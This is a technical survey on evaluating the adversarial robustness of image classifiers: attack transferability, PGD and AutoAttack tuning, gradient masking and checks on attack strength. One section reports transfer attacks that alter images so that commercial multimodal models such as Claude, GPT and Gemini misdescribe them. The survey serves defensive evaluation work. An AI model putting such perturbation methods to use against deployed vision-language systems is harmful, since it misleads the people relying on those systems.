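| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on adversarial examples from several models | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

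Running the plain attack for ten steps raised its success rate to 100% on the source model but lowered it on every other model in the table. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other source models. Plain iteration transferred worse than FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairs of different source and target models, and both exceptions had Inception v3 as the target. As they increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, the plain attack's transfer success gradually fell, while the momentum attack's stayed high.

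Dong and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the regions where models make errors. Different networks learn similar boundaries between classes, but each also has small pockets of error that the others lack. A plain iterative attack follows the gradient into the nearest pocket and stays there. They measured the angle between successive steps and confirmed that momentum makes the steps more consistent. This consistency may carry the attack past the pocket to a region where several models err.

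However, Dong and colleagues' sweep varied the step size as well as the number of steps. They set the step size α to ε/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, so longer attacks took smaller steps. With ε = 16 and ten steps, each step is 1.6. If the gradient for a pixel value points up seven times and down three times, that value ends only 6.4 above where it started, whereas FGSM would have moved it by the full 16. The plain iterative attack may therefore transfer badly partly because it changes pixel values by less than ε allows. Dong and colleagues mention this possibility, noting that steadier directions produce larger changes under the ℓ2 norm and that this may help transfer.

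A later study supports the idea of narrow pockets more directly. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, looked for adversarial images that still work after a further small change. At each step, their method finds the nearby change that hurts the attack most, then improves the attack there. With 400 iterations on ResNet-50, adding this method to a plain iterative attack raised its untargeted success against Inception v3 from 34.6% to 57.0%. In plots, the source model's loss was also flatter around the resulting images. This is good evidence that avoiding narrow pockets helps transfer, but it does not show that such pockets caused the rebound against the smoothing filters, because a filtered ResNet-152 is much closer to its source than one architecture is to another.

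### When more iterations help

Longer attacks do not always transfer worse. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the step size fixed as they increased the number of steps. Their attack, computed on Inception v3 with a budget of 16, combined momentum, random image resizing and gradient smoothing. With a step size of 1.6, the first ten steps cannot exceed the budget. After that, the attack has to clip some changes but can keep adjusting the rest.

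Increasing the attack from 10 to 50 iterations raised success against three ordinarily trained models by 6.9% on average across ten step sizes. Against three adversarially trained models, success rose and then fell as the attack ran longer, and Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting. Small steps also worked better than large ones against the adversarially trained models. They attribute this to the models' loss surfaces resembling the source model's less closely, so that only a small step can find a suitable point.

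They largely removed the later fall by hiding a random selection of pixels from the source network before each gradient calculation, so the attack was computed on many slightly different versions of the image. With this change, success against the adversarially trained models was 15.5% higher at 200 iterations than at 10. Qin and colleagues also found that their method needed more iterations than the attacks it improved. It was slightly less successful than them early on and much more successful later.

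Extra iterations can therefore make an attack too specific if they only refine it against one fixed network, but they can find changes that work more widely if the attack keeps varying the image or the test conditions. An evaluator can easily check a rebound like the one in the smoothing study by repeating the attack with momentum or random transformations. If the rebound disappears, overfitting is a likely cause.

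### An iteration sweep on six commercial models

Current systems show a similar curve, although it is unclear how much of it is real. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked multimodal language models, which accept both images and text. They could not access the commercial targets' gradients, so they computed the attack on five openly available models. The attack altered a source image within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 until those models represented it much like a chosen target image.

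They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered image and the target image in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The six commercial models were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google. With 100 image pairs per model, each mean averages 600 results.

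| Iterations | Mean success rate | Successes out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% | 417 |
| 300 | 85.5% | 513 |
| 400 | 82.5% | 495 |
| 500 | 84.5% | 507 |

Attack success fell on all six models between 300 and 400 iterations. At 500, it was higher than at 300 on two models, unchanged on one and lower on three. Jia and colleagues conclude that running more than 300 iterations does not consistently help, and keep 300 as their default.

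For a single model, 100 pairs are too few to detect small differences. At a success rate of 85%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 3.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. A change of a few points on one model is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The mean is more precise, but probably not as precise as 600 independent results would be. If every model received the same 100 pairs, as in the study's other comparisons, one unusually easy or difficult image could affect all six results. In the least favourable case, the models would succeed and fail together and there would be only 100 independent results. Treating the runs at different lengths as independent samples gives these limits:

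| Comparison | Difference | Standard error with 600 independent results | Standard error with only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 300 iterations | +16.0 points | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 to 400 iterations | −3.0 points | 2.1 points | 5.2 points |

The rise from 100 to 300 iterations is more than two and a half standard errors even in the worst case, so it is very likely real. The fall from 300 to 400 is less than one and a half standard errors even in the best case, so it could be due to chance. The agreement between the six models is also weak evidence that the fall is real, because shared images can make all their results fall together by chance.

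Repeating the same pairs at each length allows a sharper test, which compares how many results changed from success to failure with how many changed the other way. The fall from 513 to 495 is a net loss of 18. If 18 successes became failures and no failures became successes, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 60 successes became failures and 42 failures became successes, the net loss would still be 18, but it would be within the usual 95% limits for chance, even if the results were independent. Both cases give the same mean success rates, so the published averages fit a plateau after 300 iterations as well as they fit a decline.

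The 100 pairs may also have been unusually easy. With the same default settings, Jia and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 85.5% on the 100 pairs and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs, and all six models had a lower rate on the larger set. Chance would not usually produce a gap of 10.5 points, even if the 100 pairs provide only 100 independent results. Tuning may have contributed to the gap, because Jia and colleagues also chose several of the attack's other settings by their success on 100 pairs per model.

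In the same study, Jia and colleagues passed their altered images through several standard filters before giving them to the six models. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the mean success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value of a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, reduced it to 60.5%. The median filter is therefore a poor defence even against an attack designed without accounting for it. The test did not measure how much protection the filter would offer against an attack designed to account for it.

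### How to run the test

A replay is most useful as the first stage of a longer evaluation. The evaluator can carry it out as follows:

1. Choose the test images before running the defence, and use the same images at every setting. If a smaller set is necessary for the long attacks, run the short attacks on that set too.
2. Compute attacks of several lengths on the unprotected model, for example 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps. State how the step size changes with length. Save the images without lossy compression, and check after loading them that they are still within the perturbation budget.
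3. Replay every saved set at every defence strength, including zero. Run the unaltered images through the same settings to measure clean accuracy.
4. Record the result for each image. Count an image as robust at a given defence strength only if it survives all the attacks, and use the changes on individual images to judge whether a reversal exceeds sampling error.
5. Recompute the attack through the defence at each strength, so that the search responds to the filtered image. If the filter blocks gradients, the attacker will need an approximation.

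Varying both the number of attack steps and the filter setting can reveal reversals that a single row or column of results could hide. Testing only 20-step attacks would miss a rebound at 100 steps, and testing only one filter setting would not show whether the filter was already doing more harm than good.

The recomputed attack then shows how much of the apparent robustness came from the replay. Suppose a filter's accuracy under replay is 66% at 50 steps and 70% at 200, but 14% and 9% under recomputed attacks. Accuracy no longer rises with more steps, and most of the apparent protection is gone. If the recomputed attack succeeds less often than the replay, the new search is at fault, because it could have used the saved images. The evaluator should restart the search from those images and keep every replayed image that already succeeded.

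## Running standard attacks against the full defence

After the replay, the evaluator runs a gradient attack on the complete system, including every filter, resizing step and random component. The usual order of work is:

1. Compute gradients through the whole defended system.
2. Choose a loss that still gives a usable gradient when the model is very confident.
3. Tune the step size on that particular model.
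4. Add random restarts.
5. Double the number of iterations until the success rate stops rising.

Suppose the defence is a mean filter with a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Each original pixel then contributes one ninth to nine smoothed pixels, so by the chain rule its gradient is the average of the gradients at those nine pixels. A fine checkerboard nearly cancels out in this average. An attack computed through the filter therefore makes coarser changes, which survive the smoothing. Standard software calculates these gradients automatically, except for operations such as rounding, for which the attacker has to supply an approximation.

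Attacking the whole system can greatly change the measured accuracy. In their 2019 benchmark, Dong and colleagues put JPEG compression in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is much like PGD without the random start. Accuracy was 80.9% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, it fell to 58.9% when they computed the attack on another network, and to 3.2% when they computed it through the compression with an approximate gradient.

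### Choosing the loss

Most attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log *p_y*, where *p_y* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If *z_i* is the logit of class *i*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model gives the right answer a probability *p_y* close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0 and both terms nearly vanish, which is called saturation. Under ℓ∞, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient is a problem only when the computer rounds it to exactly zero.

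Suppose a model has two classes, with a logit of 120 for the correct class and 0 for the other. The wrong class has a probability of e^−120, or about 10^−52. Single-precision arithmetic cannot store a positive number much below 10^−45, so the computer records the two probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. The gradient is then zero, and PGD does not change the image. Dividing both logits by 100 gives 1.2 and 0. The prediction is the same, but the wrong class now has a probability of 0.23, so PGD can change the image.

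Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every gradient entry was zero until they divided the logits by a constant. The same 100-step attack then worked much better. Without the division, a cross-entropy attack left 79.7% accuracy, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack with a different loss left 41.2%.

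One alternative is the CW loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. It contains no probabilities, so it does not saturate in this way, and it is positive exactly when the model makes an error. However, it still grows or shrinks with the logits, so a defence could in principle cause numerical problems by rescaling them to an extreme. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

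$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_y}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here *z_wrong* is the highest logit of any wrong class, and *z_1st* and *z_3rd* are the largest and third-largest logits overall. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the other two classes have 9 and 2, the loss is −3/10, or −0.3. Multiplying every logit by ten or adding five to each leaves the loss unchanged. Like the CW loss, the DLR loss is positive only for misclassified images. An attack that keeps its highest-loss image therefore cannot discard a misclassified image in favour of a correctly classified one, which can happen with cross-entropy.

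Croce and Hein found little average difference between the CW and DLR losses across their models, but the DLR loss failed less badly. On individual models, the best CW attack left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than the best DLR attack did, and at most 5 points lower.

### Step size and restarts

PGD may never use the whole budget if its step is too small. At ε = 8, twenty steps of 0.1 can move a pixel value by only 2. PGD can also jump over the best values if its step is too large. Suppose a pixel value must stay between 92 and 108 and the loss is highest at 100. A step of 16 takes the value from 92 to 108 and back for as long as the attack runs.

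The best step size also differs between models. Croce and Hein ran plain PGD with the DLR loss for 100 iterations and five restarts on each model they tested. The table shows the robust accuracy they measured for three CIFAR-10 defences, with the result of their full set of attacks in the last column.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Full set of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.4% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
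| "Free" adversarial training, a low-cost version | 45.5% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| Jacobian adversarially regularised networks | 9.5% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 0.3% |

Each step size gives the strongest attack on one of the three defences. An evaluator who always used ε/4 would overestimate the first defence's robustness by more than 15 points compared with a step of 2ε. Steps that large usually work badly, and Croce and Hein regard PGD with a step of 2ε as a kind of informed random search. They suspect that defences against which it works best have distorted the loss surface, which is a reason to test those defences for misleading gradients.

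Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adds momentum and adjusts the step size as it runs, starting from 2ε. It checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-iteration run come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. The attack therefore explores the budget with large steps early on and refines the result with small ones later.

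Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that had fixed step sizes, with and without momentum. APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. Its average gain over the best single version was only 0.8 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with DLR, so its main advantage is that it doesn't need tuning for each model.

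Restarts help when success depends on where the search begins. If an attack from a random start succeeds 20% of the time, at least one of five independent starts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the loss is saturated and its gradient is zero throughout the budget, restarts cannot help, because the attack never moves from its starting point.

### Doubling the iterations

The evaluator now runs the attack for, say, 25, 50, 100 and 200 iterations. If accuracy is 58%, 52%, 50.5% and 50.4%, the attack has converged, because the last doubling lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. APGD's checkpoints depend on the planned number of iterations, so the evaluator should pool the successes from all its runs.

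An attack can converge under its current settings even when a different attack would reach a higher loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes on four adversarially trained models. Whatever the step size, PGD tended to level off at a lower loss than APGD reached.

The defence with the saturated loss is a more extreme example. All six versions of PGD, and APGD as well, left exactly 78.94% accuracy when they used cross-entropy, although the true robust accuracy was at most 40.2%. The step size made no difference because there was almost no gradient to follow. An evaluator could mistake the agreement between these attacks for confirmation of the higher figure.

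A small study of PGD's path illustrates the same limit. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss at every step of a 20-step attack on three versions of a small network that sorts Fashion-MNIST clothing images into ten classes. One version had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Under attack at ε = 0.1, the average loss levelled off on all three, although their robust accuracies were 0%, 73.0% and 75.3% respectively. The loss curve can therefore flatten even when the defence fails completely.

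Durgule also argues that models with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. The two adversarially trained versions ended with mean losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but had robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%. However, the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2, which weakens the comparison. At ε = 0.1 the two versions are about equally robust, so similar losses are expected. The figures do show that convergence at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another. The study covers a single small architecture and uses only PGD attacks.

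### Reading a plateau on the two benchmark curves

In their benchmark, Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against attack strength and against the perturbation budget ε. Together, the two curves help to distinguish an attack that has finished its search from a model that is robust. For the second curve, they fixed the attack strength and found, for each image, the smallest budget at which the attack fooled the model. For attacks such as BIM, they did this with a binary search, which assumes that an attack that works at one budget also works at every larger one.

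A plateau above zero on the attack-strength curve is normal. It can occur because the model is robust and some images have no adversarial example within the budget, or because the attack is stuck. The height of the plateau does not indicate which is the cause.

The ε curve is more informative because its right-hand end is known in advance. Once the budget is large enough to turn any image solid grey, accuracy cannot exceed chance, so if accuracy stays high at very large budgets, the attack is failing. In the benchmark, iterative white-box attacks drove the accuracy of all eight CIFAR-10 models to zero as ε grew.

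Random self-ensemble, one of the eight defences, adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Its clean accuracy was 86.1%. Dong and colleagues attacked it with BIM, using gradients averaged over the noise, and with three score-based attacks that could make up to 20,000 queries.

| Attack on random self-ensemble | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 | Median smallest change that worked (pixel scale 0 to 1) |
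|---|---|---|
| NES (score-based) | 79.7% | 0.293 |
| SPSA (score-based) | 78.7% | 0.208 |
| NATTACK (score-based) | 48.6% | 0.031 |
| BIM with averaged gradients (white-box) | 23.5% | 0.018 |

NES estimates the gradient by moving the image by 0.001 in a random direction and by 0.001 in the opposite direction, then dividing the difference in loss by 0.002. If the defence's noise shifts that difference by 0.01, the estimated slope is wrong by 5. Averaging over 100 directions reduces the error, but it may still be larger than the true gradient.

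The 79.7% alone overstates the defence's strength. As the last column shows, NES needed changes of about 75 steps on the 0 to 255 scale to fool the model on half the images, while BIM needed fewer than 5. Dong and colleagues conclude that randomised defences are quite resistant to query-based attacks. That is fair for these particular attacks, but the defence's worst-case accuracy is at most 23.5%.

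They also found that the ranking of two defences can depend on ε. TRADES, a form of adversarial training, was more accurate than standard PGD training at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at ε = 0.15. However, they used the same attack settings for every defence and left the effect of tuning to later work, so some of the differences between curves may reflect how well the default settings suited each model.

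### What AutoAttack combines

A single attack can converge to the wrong answer, so it helps to run several that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

- **APGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong answer, in one run of 100 iterations. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which is useful against randomised defences, where an image that only just fools the model may fail on the next draw. It is weak when the loss saturates.
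- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** tries to reach each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. It copes with rescaled logits and can find an error that an untargeted search misses. The targeted loss puts the target's logit in place of the highest wrong one and averages the third and fourth logits in the denominator. With the original denominator, the loss would be stuck at −1 whenever the target ranked third.
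- **FAB**, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it. Because it uses the gradients of the logits and no cross-entropy loss, saturated probabilities do not stop it. It suits randomised defences badly, since its images lie so close to the boundary that a little noise can undo them.
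- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve the attack's score, for up to 5,000 queries. It can therefore succeed where the gradients are useless, though it is usually weaker than the others where they are good.

Results on four defences show why the mixture matters. The figures are robust accuracies from Croce and Hein. The perturbation limit is ε = 0.3 for the MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits, and about 8/255 for the other three.

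| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement for the usual training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial training on MNIST (Mądry and colleagues) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

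Attacks using the cross-entropy loss fail almost completely on the first defence, but those using the targeted DLR loss succeed on every image. On k-Winners-Take-All, whose outputs jump as the input changes, FAB fails completely and the gradient-free attack does best. For bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

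Even AutoAttack's combination of attacks can stop too early. When Croce and Hein attacked k-Winners-Take-All again with 10,000 Square Attack queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images, so AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was far too high. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Later researchers found a defence against which it was much less effective than an attack designed for that defence.

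### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published in 2019 and 2020. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the worst case, the accuracy of an MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

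In the single exception, the difference was 0.03 points. The defence's developers had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack's gradient attacks take at most 1,900 iterations per image, and its Square Attack adds 5,000 queries.

For the randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, gave Square Attack fewer iterations and left FAB out. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

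Some of the original developers had used only part of the test set, so a gap of a point or less may mean little, but the large gaps are hard to explain that way. The most robust models that remained used variants of adversarial training. These results describe the defences and testing habits of that period and do not rank current defences.

### Comparing the attacks themselves

An evaluator also has to decide which attacks to trust. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

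For each image, they recorded the smallest successful change that the attack found, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. They then combined the smallest changes found by all the attacks into a best-known curve. An attack's score, which they call optimality, compares the areas under the two:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*}$$

Here ρ is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. *A* is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and *A\** is the area under the best-known curve. Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 2 and 4. Then ε₀ is 4 and *A\** is 3. If the tested attack needs changes of 3 and 5, its area is 3.5, and its optimality is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%.

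Comparing attacks at an equal number of iterations would be unfair, because an iteration may take two passes through the network in one attack and many more in another. Cinà and colleagues therefore wrapped each model in a program that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack at a common limit. The program also keeps the best image found so far, which prevents silent successes, where an attack finds an adversarial image but returns a later one that fails.

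A few attacks did consistently well, including APGD and three minimum-norm methods called σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. APGD was slower than PDPGD, particularly on ImageNet. The quality of the code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors, and some attacks crashed under certain conditions. One library's version of APGD had an optimality of 26% on CIFAR-10, meaning that it achieved only about a quarter of the reduction in area that the best-known results did. Cinà and colleagues report that the original APGD code was close to optimal.

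Before testing a new defence, the evaluator can check the attack code by running it on a public model with a known result. AutoAttack left 44.0% accuracy on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released, so an implementation that leaves 55% at the same budget needs fixing.

An attack with a high optimality score may still do poorly against a new defence. The score is an average over the models in the benchmark, and the best-known curve is built only from the results of the tested attacks. These attacks all follow gradients, so if a defence weakened them all in the same way, the best of them would still score close to 100%.

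## Recognising gradient masking

Under gradient masking, a model's gradients lead nowhere useful, which hides adversarial examples without removing them.

Suppose an input is a single number, originally 0, and the attacker may change it to anything from −1 to 1. The model misclassifies only inputs between 0.5 and 0.7, so a perfect attacker always succeeds. Whether PGD succeeds depends on the shape of the loss curve.

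| Loss curve | Gradient at 0 | Result of PGD with small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to a peak at 0.6 | Positive | Climbs to the peak and succeeds |
| Flat up to 0.5, then jumps | Zero | Never moves |
| Rises slowly to 0.6, but with fine, steep ripples | Positive or negative, depending on the nearest ripple | Gets stuck on a ripple |
| Has a small hump at −0.2 and a dip at 0.1 before the peak at 0.6 | Negative | Climbs the hump and stays there |

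The model is equally vulnerable in all four cases. Random restarts help on the curve with the hump, because a search that starts just to the right of the dip climbs to the peak. On the flat curve, they help only if a starting point lands among the errors.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted loss curves by moving CIFAR-10 images in the direction of their gradients. On an undefended network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. On a robust network without masking, it rose much less. On networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell away fast, so the gradient led to a small nearby peak.

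### Masking by design and masking by training

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. A defence that rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels causes them, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Numerical errors can also cause shattered gradients.

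Stochastic gradients come from defences that use new random numbers for each prediction. If a defence resizes the image at random, the attacker's gradient is correct for one size and may be misleading for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds. Over 50 rounds, a derivative of 0.1 in each gives a product of 10^−50, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, while a derivative of 10 gives 10^50, which is too large to store.

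Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking.

Gradient masking can also arise during training, even if no component of the defence blocks gradients. Training on one-step attacks is a known cause. Gomes trained a network on FGSM images with ε = 16/255, and it classified 71.0% of clean test images correctly. Under an FGSM attack, its accuracy rose to 77.0% at ε = 8/255 and 88.5% at ε = 16/255. Under PGD its accuracy was 0% at both budgets, so the training had made FGSM ineffective without making the network more robust.

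An evaluator can often find designed masking by searching the code for operations such as rounding or random resizing. Learned masking doesn't appear in the code, so the evaluator has to infer it from how attacks behave.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masking, and caution that the list may not cover every case.

An iterative attack can reach the same image as a one-step attack with the same budget and then try to improve it. If the one-step attack still does better, the iterative attack has probably got stuck on a local peak, like the hump at −0.2. A badly chosen step size, too few steps or code that returns the last image instead of the best one can produce the same result even on a model with good gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step for a single input and trying smaller steps if the attack does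 not make fairly steady progress. The comparison only works for white-box attacks, because one-step images often transfer better to other models.

Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, since a white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. If they do, the gradients may be masked, or the evaluator may have put unequal effort into the two, for example by allowing 5,000 queries but only ten PGD steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image and checking what the images where only the black-box attack succeeded have in common. A small gap is not a reason to dismiss a defence. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by two percentage points on the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. For randomised defences, the absence of a gap is weak evidence that the gradients are not masked, because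 current gradient-free attacks work badly on these defences.

An unbounded attack should succeed on every image, because it can replace the image with one from another class. If it fails, robustness cannot be the reason. The cause may be zero gradients or an unsuitable loss, but it may also be that the steps are too short or too few to use the budget.

Random search should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of equal size, FGSM moves every input in the harmful direction. Random changes of +ε and −ε mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically smaller by a factor of about √*n*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the effect of FGSM would be about 55 times as large. If noise fools a model, a working gradient attack should therefore fool it easily. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random samples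 on each of about a hundred images. If the model is randomised, the evaluator should check any successes by running it again with fresh random draws. Random search normally finds no errors even in undefended networks, so finding none is hardly evidence of robustness.

The last sign is that the success rate does not rise with ε, unless it is already close to 100%. If a much larger budget does not help an attack, the attack is probably not using it, because its gradients are useless or its steps are too short. A one-step attack may also have overshot.

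These signs are easy to miss. Gomes tested the networks below with 25-step PGD, the score-based attack SPSA and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy under attack, at ε = 8/255 unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | PGD, ε = 16/255 | PGD, unbounded | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
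| Gradient clipping during training | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% |

PGD overestimated the robustness of adversarial interpolation and feature scatter by about 30 points. Yet SPSA beat PGD by only half a point on each, and the unbounded attack failed on 4% of the images for adversarial interpolation and on none for feature scatter. Doubling the budget hardly lowered accuracy, which is the best clue to gradient masking. The network with gradient clipping passes all four of these comparisons, although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from 11.5% to zero.

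### Indicators of attack failure

The warning signs of gradient masking appear in attack results. Pintor and colleagues look for the causes by monitoring the attack while it runs, and they define six indicators, each with a suggested fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use a smooth approximation of the component that causes the problem |
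| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over many random draws |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
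| Transfer failure | The image fools the model used to compute the attack but not the real target | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Suppose the loss at an input is 0.50, and the loss at nearby points differs from this by 0.10 on average. The relative change is 20%, so the indicator for unstable predictions fires. For incomplete optimisation, suppose an attack lowers its loss from 2.0 to 0.5, and the loss was 0.53 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps contributed 0.03 of the total decrease of 1.5, or 2%, so the attack stopped too early.

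Pintor and colleagues check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before running the full attack, since either problem would make the attack pointless. After the attack, they check for silent successes, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. They try the unconstrained attack only if they find none of these problems and the attack still fails.

They applied the method to seven defences whose evaluations they knew or suspected to be flawed, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator fired in every original evaluation. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network so that its last layer saturates and the computed gradient is zero. Attacking the logits directly reduced the network's accuracy from 95% to 1%. No indicator fired for PGD on an undefended network, which was left with 0% accuracy, or on an adversarially trained one, which kept 48%.

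This is good evidence that the indicators detect familiar faults, but it does not show how often they would miss unfamiliar ones, because Pintor and colleagues chose defences whose problems researchers already understood. Even the repaired attack on defensive distillation failed on one image in 100 on which APGD with the DLR loss succeeded, and no indicator fired for it. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain.

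### Planting a known adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a problem that certainly has a solution. They modify the defended network so that every test image has at least one adversarial example, and then check whether the attack finds one. For each image, the usual procedure is:

1. Draw 999 random images from inside the perturbation budget and one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε.
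2. Run these images and the original through the defended network as far as its last layer, and keep the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner image and one for all the others. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the attack on this new classifier, starting from the original image.

The corner image is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds no adversarial example is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 95%.

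They also run a random attack with a similar number of tries, to make sure the test is not too easy. The evaluator can make it harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted image. One defence had kept 32% accuracy against PGD, 8% against APGD and less than 1% against FAB. As the test became harder, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB's score stayed perfect. However, if the test is too hard, an attack that works well on the real defence may fail it.

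Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 defences that stronger attacks could break, and it flagged 11 of the evaluations. In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was optimising against a network that kept changing. After they fixed this and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the test score was perfect and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

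Some defences also include a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the ordinary test if the detector rarely rejects anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must instead find an image that the detector rejects. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

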